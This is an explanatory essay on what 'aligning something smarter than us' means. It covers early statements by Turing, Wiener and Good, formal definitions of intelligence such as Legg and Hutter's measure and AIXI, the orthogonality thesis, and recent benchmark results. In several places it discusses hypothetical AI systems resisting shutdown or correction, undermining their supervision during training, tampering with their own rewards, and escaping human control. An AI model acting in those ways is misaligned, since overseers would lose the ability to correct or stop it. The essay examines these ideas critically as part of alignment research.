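# What "smarter than us" means in AI alignment, and whether greater intelligence implies resistance to control

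## What is being asked when people speak of aligning something smarter than themselves?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers and companies often describe its hardest part as aligning something smarter than ourselves, but this description leaves it unclear why greater intelligence would make alignment harder. They may mean that a smarter system would want to resist control, that it could resist successfully, or that the idea of "controlling" something smarter than oneself makes no sense. People hold these claims in different combinations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

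The problem has become practical. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research there.

### Early statements of the problem

Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines more intelligent than people in two BBC radio broadcasts of 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reprints the main passages of both. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", first aired on 15 May, Turing said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species, much as they would if the pig or the rat overtook them. He went further in the other broadcast, "Intelligent Machinery,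 a Heretical Theory", saying that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

That "therefore" is not justified, because Turing gave no reason why the machines would want control and no longer mentioned the power switch from the May broadcast. Still, the passage should not be treated as a worked-out prediction. Gonçalves reads the broadcasts as satire with a serious point, aimed mainly at intellectuals who feared for their own standing, but also holds that Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible.

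Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that slaveholders want something self-contradictory: a slave who is both intelligent enough to be useful and subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, in the sentence that later writers quote most readily. He gave the example of a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman, and thought the philosopher must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

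Wiener uses the word "complete" twice in that sentence, which leaves room for a very intelligent machine that is obedient nearly all the time. He did not write that any gain in intelligence reduces obedience. The Greek slave illustrates the sentence only loosely. His story shows that the cleverer party is able to get his own way, but the sentence is about whether two properties can exist together in one being, and a story about one slave does not settle that.

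Most of Wiener's article concerns a danger that doesn't require machines to disobey. The draughts-playing programs of the time could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and Wiener expected machines to act faster than their operators could understand them, so that operators would not know when to switch them off. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does this without being clever or resisting control. Wiener explicitly said that machines may outdo people at a task without surpassing them in intelligence. He therefore advised checking, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that its purpose is the one people want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

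In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1959) foresaw a machine good enough to design a better machine, followed by an "explosion" that could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing about such machines would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". In the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

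Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times an estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, "although the sign is uncertain".

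Good's condition is strange because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. He apparently doubted that they would work it out unaided, so the machine must be willing to help before anyone can compel it. The 1965 wording is therefore closer to the 1959 wording than it first appears, since safety in both depends on what the machine is disposed to do. Good's "intelligence explosion" later became a starting point for organised work on AI risk. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with it and sets out the aims of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

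In July 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this idea the goal of a research team. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), called for technical breakthroughs to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us". OpenAI put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, and set a four-year deadline. According to the explainer *What is superalignment?*, Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers left, and the team no longer existed by May 2024.

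OpenAI's stated reason for alarm differs from those of Turing, Wiener and Good. Its main alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. OpenAI argued that this method will stop working because people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. This failure does not require a model that resists control. If the raters cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, training will reward both. But the same announcement also mentioned an AI "going rogue", and a footnote mentioned models that might detect and undermine their supervision during training. Those worries do require a system that works against its supervisors, so the announcement used "much smarter than us" for at least two different problems.

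### The terms

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* defines an agent loosely, as anything that perceives and acts in some environment, which might include a thermostat. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also requires an agent to pursue objectives, guided by a model of the world. His example is a traveller who wants to be in New York and so buys a flight, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. Most arguments about resistance to control need an agent of Carlsmith's kind, because a system without objectives has none to protect by resisting.

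A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to something else. A traveller who buys a plane ticket to New York wants the ticket as a means of getting there. Being in New York may also be an instrumental goal, if the traveller is going only to see a sister.

"Alignment" has no single agreed meaning. OpenAI's definition, in which the system follows human intent, is close to the everyday one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collected dozens of definitions of the control problem and related concepts. In some, the system does what its operators intend, and in others it does what people would want after long, careful thought. These can conflict in practice, since the second kind of system might refuse an order that its owner had not thought through.

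Control, the power to set, change or stop what a system does, is different from alignment. An aligned system might do exactly what people want even though nobody could stop it if it did otherwise, so it would not be under control. People can also control a misaligned system, such as one with hostile aims that is securely locked up.

Resistance means acting to prevent an authorised person from stopping, correcting or redirecting the system. Error and misunderstanding do not count as resistance, even when they cause great damage, so Wiener's bottle factory is not resisting its owner. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. An agent can fail to be corrigible without resisting, for instance by not helping an operator who has overlooked a fault in it.

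A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word standard, and Brundage's (2015) review of the book defines the term similarly. A program that beats everyone only at chess, or even only at proving theorems, does not qualify. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter, since the machine must far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.

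People disagree about what "intelligence" means, and some disputes about smarter machines depend on which meaning a writer has in mind. "Capability" is a safer term for much of what researchers measure, because it describes what a system can do under a stated test and implies nothing about the system's inner workings or wishes.

### The motive, ability and consistency questions

The manager of a small firm might employ a brilliant accountant. She keeps the books and knows the passwords, and the clients trust her and call her when something goes wrong. If she ignored one of the manager's instructions, he would probably not find out until she had got her way. She doesn't do this because she likes the work and thinks the decisions are his to make.

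The motive question is whether an agent would want to resist, and the ability question is whether it could resist successfully. The accountant could resist but doesn't want to. A resentful junior clerk in her place, with no passwords and no clients, would gladly defy the manager but couldn't. The two firms would look equally orderly from outside, but the manager would have to do different work to keep them that way. He must keep the accountant's goodwill, while with the clerk he should be careful about who gets the passwords.

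The consistency question is whether controlling a far more intelligent agent is a coherent idea. The manager controls the accountant in the sense that his instructions settle what happens in the firm, but not in the sense that he could enforce them against her will. Suppose he then tells her to follow her own better judgement in everything and also to do exactly as he says. Once her judgement departs from his orders, she cannot do both, however loyal or powerless she is. For AI, the question is whether "a superintelligence under human control" is contradictory in the same way or resembles ordinary management, where less expert people direct more expert ones every day.

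An agent needs both the motive and the ability to overthrow its operators deliberately, so a firm "no" to either question would rule that out. Neither "no" would protect anyone from the bottle factory. If the idea of control turned out to be inconsistent, an agent with good motives could still produce good results, but it would be wrong to say that the people who benefited were in charge.

The accountant example shows only that the answers can differ. She grew up among other people, has a reputation to lose, and is subject to the law. The dispute is about whether an artificial agent would share her attitude.

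Two well-known positions are at opposite ends of that dispute. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Yann LeCun holds, in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and wrote the article with Tony Zador (Turing Post, *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*). LeCun now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

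LeCun's and Yampolskiy's positions do not conflict about motive, though they sound like opposites. Yampolskiy writes that a superintelligence is "not rebelling, it is uncontrollable to begin with", so his claim would stand even if LeCun were entirely right about what intelligent machines would want.

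## What does "intelligence" mean in these arguments, and what makes one agent smarter than another?

Whether a smarter machine would resist control depends partly on how "smarter" is defined. If a definition of intelligence requires the pursuit of goals, then every intelligent system has goals by definition, and we learn nothing about machines by saying so. Similarly, if the definition includes getting one's way, a smarter machine is better able to resist control by definition. None of the definitions below mentions resistance, but some include goals, and one also includes power.

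### Success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed that definition as a formula.

An environment here is anything an agent can interact with, such as a maze, a game of chess or a coin-guessing game. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter require the rewards in any one environment to total at most 1, so an agent's expected total there, written V, is between 0 and 1.

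There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They measure the complexity of an environment μ by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, written K(μ), and they halve the weight for every extra bit. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is then the weighted sum of its expected rewards over E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate:

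$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The weights come from Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They wanted a measure that would, on average, reward agents for using Occam's razor.

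Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three environments exist.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.575, and agent B scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.1125 = 0.4625. A therefore counts as more intelligent, even though B does better in two of the three environments.

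Under this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low intelligence. It gets a high reward at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and the machine is useless everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. They were unsure whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling the human senses. So nobody knows how high a machine would have to score on this measure to be "smarter than us".

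AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute for the measure and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

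### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in one programming language might take a page in another, so anyone using the formula has to pick a language, or more exactly a "reference machine" that runs the programs. Suppose that on a second machine the lengths in the example are reversed, so that the first environment needs 3 bits and the third only 1. The weights are now 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. A's score falls to 0.3125 and B's rises to 0.65. By this measure, B is now more than twice as intelligent as A, even though both agents behave exactly as before.

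Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. They had some grounds for this, since any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. This is harmless for an agent that only has to predict a sequence, because the switch adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. In the example, however, a change of at most two bits multiplied or divided a weight by up to four, which was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

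An agent that has to act may never catch up, because a wrong action can have permanent consequences and the agent never learns the results of actions it avoids. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how extreme this problem can be by proving that for any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a computer could follow, some reference machine gives that policy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The result was a criticism of Hutter's own measure.

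The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a given policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. The reference machine is then chosen so that this environment has a very short program and therefore carries almost all the weight. An agent that follows the policy does about as well as any agent can, while one that departs from it loses nearly all the reward it could have earned. This works for any policy, including "do nothing". Conversely, a version of AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

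Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but the rigging is small. Getting within a thousandth of the maximum takes a machine that needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Excluding such machines in favor of natural ones would also require a definition of "natural", which nobody has managed to give. One attempt ranked universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to demand a short translation program between the chosen machine and some standard one, but as Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out, this just moves the choice to the standard machine.

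*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the weights. It endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments. This seems fair. Even if simple hypotheses are the best guesses about an unknown world, people who call something smart may care more about how it performs in complex settings, such as hospitals and stock markets.

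These objections rule out a single objective measure of intelligence. They are less of a problem for the informal idea, because people can still compare two agents if they specify which tasks they care about and how much each one matters. But "A is smarter than B" then means only that A does better on those tasks, weighted in that way.

### A high score does not imply resistance

Legg and Hutter's definition includes goals. They allowed that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but thought its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Whoever designs the environment, not the agent, sets the goal by deciding what earns reward.

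Leike and Hutter observed that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because swapping every reward r for 1 − r turns the agent that collects the most reward into the one that collects the least. An agent with AIXI's full abilities that tries to minimise its reward gets the lowest possible score. Most people would call that agent brilliant, but the formula ranks it below an agent that acts at random. A high score therefore requires both competence and a disposition to pursue whatever the environment rewards, so if anything, the formula counts a kind of compliance as part of intelligence.

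Imagine an environment in which a working agent is asked to stop, and receives a reward of 1 if it stops and 0 if it carries on. Its expected reward is the probability that it stops. An agent that scores 0.95 therefore stops more reliably than one that scores 0.6, perhaps because the lower scorer often fails to recognise the request. If carrying on were rewarded instead, the higher scorer would ignore the request more reliably. So the definition doesn't imply resistance, and greater intelligence in this sense could make an agent more or less likely to stop, depending on which behaviour is rewarded.

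This argument has two limits. First, it concerns the score in one environment, and an agent with a higher overall score may do worse there, as A did in two environments out of three. Second, the formula treats the reward as outside the agent's control. Legg and Hutter noted that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, and they compared this to a person taking drugs. In a real machine, people and hardware produce the reward, and a capable agent might find a way to interfere with them. Stopping when asked might then no longer bring the most reward, even if the designers had meant it to.

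### Hitting small targets, and the confusion with power

In an October 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed measuring how small a target an agent can hit. His method ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it brought about. The smaller this fraction, the more impressive the result. The base-2 logarithm of the fraction's inverse is the agent's "optimization power" in bits. For example, if an agent gets its fourth favourite of 1,024 possible outcomes, the fraction is 4/1,024, or 1/256, which is the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. The agent's optimization power is then 8 bits.

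The brilliant saboteur does well on this measure because Yudkowsky starts from the agent's preferences, whoever set its goals. But to use the measure, we need to know or infer those preferences. We also need a baseline, since an agent deserves no credit for an outcome that would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the various outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

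A larger difficulty is that the number of bits depends on what the agent is in a position to do. One early reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* wrote that it was unclear how the idea differed from wealth and power. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about things that Einstein could not, but nobody would call him more intelligent. A third described a vastly intelligent AI on a disk with sensors and a power supply but no way to affect the world. It steers nothing, so it has no optimisation power. A powerful agent can also score low if its goal is easy to meet. An AI that only wants a certain coin not to land heads can score no more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds machinery around a star to make sure that the coin is gone.

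Yudkowsky partly answered this at the end of the post, where he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than bits in a single domain. The village idiot fails the cross-domain test because all his bits come from one password, and the builder of the star machinery is hardly efficient. The AI on the disk is harder to fit into this definition, because calling it intelligent requires imagining what it would do if someone connected it to something, and that depends on what they connect it to.

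On this view, an agent has goals by definition, and it has power by definition too unless one carefully separates power from intelligence. Someone who calls a machine "more intelligent", meaning that it steers the world more successfully, has already said that it tends to get its way. Resistance still doesn't follow, because an agent whose strongest preference was to obey would use that ability to obey. But the definition already supplies most of the argument from "more intelligent" to "harder to stop".

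The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that power is what is at stake and that the literature on superintelligence has been imprecise about intelligence. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more power because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want people to let AI systems do less than the systems can, instead of relying on them to use great power well.

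Their distinction between capability and power fits the accountant of the previous section, whose hold over the firm came from her passwords and clients as much as from her brilliance. The gap between the two may not last, since a sufficiently clever agent might find a way to acquire passwords. Whether that would be enough to win a contest with people is a separate dispute. The distinction is still useful for sorting claims, because power bears on the ability question but can't be used to infer what an agent would want to do with it.

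### Reasoning, learning and knowledge

Some definitions of intelligence focus on thinking rather than success in the world. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a given end, and an agent can do it well whatever the end is. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday. Even if this preference is irrational, the man could plan flawlessly to satisfy it, and so could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

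Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is broader than skill at planning. It covers scientific insight, social understanding and anything else that counts as cognition, and it doesn't require the system to plan for ends of its own. Bostrom remarked in 2012 that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. Broad cognitive ability and skill at planning often occur together, but some critics charge that arguments about AI risk switch from one sense of intelligence to the other.

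An AI system might be able to understand the world without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes understanding the world from agency, the ability to change the world in order to achieve goals, and proposes a "Scientist AI" with knowledge but no goals. One part of the system would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities attached. People could use it to speed up research, or to estimate the harm that another AI's proposed action might do and block the action if the risk was too high.

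If such a system worked as described, it could surpass every scientist and still have no objective to protect by resisting control. Legg and Hutter's formula would probably give it a low score, since it doesn't pursue rewards. Researchers don't yet know whether they can build a very capable predictor that stays free of goals. Bengio and colleagues spend much of their paper on ways to prevent unintended agency, such as a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. For now the proposal shows only that superhuman knowledge and the pursuit of goals are different ideas, and it gives no evidence that they will be easy to separate in practice.

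François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. One system is more intelligent than another if it needs less experience and built-in knowledge to become good at something unfamiliar. Chollet doesn't count skill itself, because developers can produce skill at a given task with enough training data or hand-written rules. By this definition, a student who learns a card game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that plays it better after ten million rounds.

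Legg and Hutter care much less about how a system gets its results. They say that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller, and that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked across a wide range of environments. Fast learners also score better on their formula because they start collecting reward sooner, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But it still affects what one should fear. A system that learned slowly, at enormous expense, and now has superhuman skill at breaking into computers is unimpressive by Chollet's standard and alarming by most others. We can't predict what a system will do with its skills from how efficiently it learned them or from whether it uses a table of answers.

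Other researchers define intelligence by a list of abilities rather than a single essence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, says that an artificial general intelligence should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human cognition, including mathematics, reading and writing, memory, visual processing and reasoning about unfamiliar problems, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60%, with almost no points for storing new long-term memories. The list does not include ambition, disobedience, or access to money or machines. Because it is based on human abilities, a machine would get no points for an ability that people lack altogether.

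Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, uses "capability" instead of "intelligence". Intelligence has no agreed definition, and he worries that applying the word to AI might "smuggle in biological priors" and lead to conclusions that are true by definition. He also treats words like "deception" and "intent" as labels for kinds of output, because several incompatible explanations of a system's internal workings can fit the same outputs. This is a sensible choice for studying whether more capable models are harder to steer, since a test cannot settle that question if the answer is built into the definitions. However, a capability score applies only to the test that produced it, and may not carry over to a different task or to the same task with better tools.

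### Smarter at what?

Agents with several abilities can't always be ranked the way people can be ranked by height. If one agent does at least as well as the other on every ability and better on at least one, it is ahead. If each is better at something, neither is ahead until somebody decides how much each ability matters. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial ordering. A and B in the invented example are such a pair, and one counted as smarter only because of the weights given to their abilities.

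Leike and Hutter proved an extreme version of this. Across all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any two policies, one can construct a "buddy environment" that rewards the first for its choice at the point where they first differ and punishes the second. This holds even when the first policy is to do nothing. So people who call one agent smarter than another are leaving most environments out of the comparison, usually without noticing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which starts without knowledge of roads. Nobody would want to ride in it, though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

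The word "smarter" causes less trouble when applied to people. Legg and Hutter report that standard intelligence tests, used properly, all measure approximately the same thing, and that the scores predict success in other mentally demanding pursuits. Someone who is very good at one kind of puzzle is likely to be good at another. This pattern was found in humans, and machines need not share it. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer running only a collection of special-purpose programs could earn a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless outside the test.

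The AI systems of 2026 are much more general than that, but still very uneven in ability. In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a deterministic linear-time method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they credited the main ideas entirely to an AI, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The same model did worse than a coin toss at judging which of two AI safety research proposals was better.

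Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) introduced the test in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers held their preference with strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the top models on general tests of AI agents, scored near the 50% expected from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below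 it.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5's gap to the researchers is therefore probably real, but the order among the models means little, and a score somewhat below 50% could be bad luck. The models may also be weak mainly on pairs whose proposals address the same research question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question.

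A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* complained that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used very little computation and had no web search. A deeper problem is that the test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows yet which proposals would have led to good research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

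Even with these reservations, the contrast with mathematics is striking. One obvious difference is that a proof can be checked, while the value of a research proposal is a matter of judgement until someone has done the research. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, also do well when their results can be checked. Each agent works on one measurable failure, such as sycophancy. It proposes a remedy, trains a model with it, and tries again until the benchmark score improves. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

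GPT-6.2 Astra is smarter than a good safety researcher at algorithms but, on this thin evidence, worse at choosing between proposals. For questions about control, it is more useful to ask about particular abilities than about overall intelligence. Such abilities include planning over long periods, persuading people, and noticing that a test is under way. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky similarly advises writers to name the specific property that causes a problem, and he thinks most alignment problems will appear well before full superintelligence.

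A system that led in every domain that matters would be smarter than any person, however one weighted the domains. Yudkowsky reserves "superintelligence" for a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either significantly better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. He includes the second option because in games like noughts and crosses, a careful child can hold any opponent to a draw. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is slightly weaker and would allow a few gaps.

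### Smarter than whom?

The "us" in "smarter than us" is vague too. Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with "any man however clever", meaning one person at a time. A contributor to Edge, a website where scientists answer broad questions, likewise measured superintelligence against "the best human brains". Yudkowsky sets a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence's estimates to be at least as good as those of "every human and human group". He compares the chance of knowing better than a superintelligence to the chance of predicting, without private information, that Microsoft's shares will rise 20% in six months. The comparison is apt because a stock market is a human group, and its prices are already better estimates than most people could make.

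These standards are far apart. A machine could outdo every living mathematician individually and still know less than all of them together with their journals, referees and computers. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of the human brain, but he describes this happening through social organisation and the accumulation of technology, which no single brain produced. Narayanan and Kapoor even say that modern humans, with their power to alter the planet's climate, are in a sense superintelligent compared with people before technology.

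If "us" includes tools, it also includes AI systems that work for people, so the bar for being "smarter than us" rises whenever AI improves. That is somewhat reassuring, but counting an AI system as part of "us" assumes that people control it, which is the point in dispute. A fair comparison would count only the tools people could still use if the system in question, and others like it, stopped cooperating. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI can run many copies of itself in parallel, and that these copies can communicate much faster than people can, so comparing one copy with one person may understate the AI's abilities.

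Who counts as "us" depends on the worry. A system that set out to overthrow its operators would face companies, armies and courts, and any machines still helping them. OpenAI's worry about human feedback involves only a single rater, and a system can be too clever for that rater many years before it can match humanity as a whole.

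## Does intelligence determine what an agent wants?

The best-known answer is no. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis, final goals on the other, and a possible agent at almost every point. One of those agents is superintelligent and wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. His reason is that an agent can use intelligence, by which he roughly means skill at planning, to pursue any goal.

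The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that urgently wants to be unintelligent may soon reduce its own intelligence.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), Yudkowsky pointed out that denying the orthogonality thesis outright has an odd consequence. A program could list possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and pick one by some criterion. If superintelligence were compatible with only one final goal, it would be impossible to build a superintelligent program of this kind with any other criterion. That is hard to believe, because a programmer could apparently change the criterion without changing the part that makes the predictions.

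Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that the methods people can use might be more restrictive. Perhaps the only workable route to superintelligence is to copy the minds of very clever people into computers and let the copies improve themselves, and the results might then have a narrow range of goals. Bostrom's thesis concerns logical possibility, so this doesn't refute it. He warned in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice, "even if we knew how to construct the intelligence part". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for swapping this modest thesis for a stronger one that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair against anyone who does so, since Bostrom's graph shows which agents are possible and gives no probabilities.

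The thesis allows for both a superintelligence that wants to exterminate people and one whose final goal is to do what its operators ask, including shutting down. Anyone who accepts it therefore can't assume that a smarter machine will be kinder or more rebellious. Bostrom noted that if designers managed to give an agent a stable goal, people could predict that it would pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent agent would do so more resourcefully. If the goal was to accept correction, a smarter agent would presumably be better at recognising when someone was trying to correct it.

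### Two senses of intelligence

Writers on AI risk usually combine the orthogonality thesis with a claim about control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

- Escape premise: people may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality premise: an agent of any intelligence can have any goal.
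- Conclusion: superintelligent AI puts humanity at risk of extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The escape premise concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, at a much higher level. The orthogonality premise concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises.

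Müller and Cannon then tried using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality premise looks false. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so an agent that greatly exceeds people in every domain should be able to do this too. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worthwhile, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't.

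Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Go-playing programs such as AlphaGo are already far better than people at pursuing a given goal, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think of these things would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Any line between the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary to them.

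They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. This comparison weakens their case, because the general changes only her instrumental goals and still wants to win the war. An agent can apparently take a very wide view of its situation without questioning its final goal.

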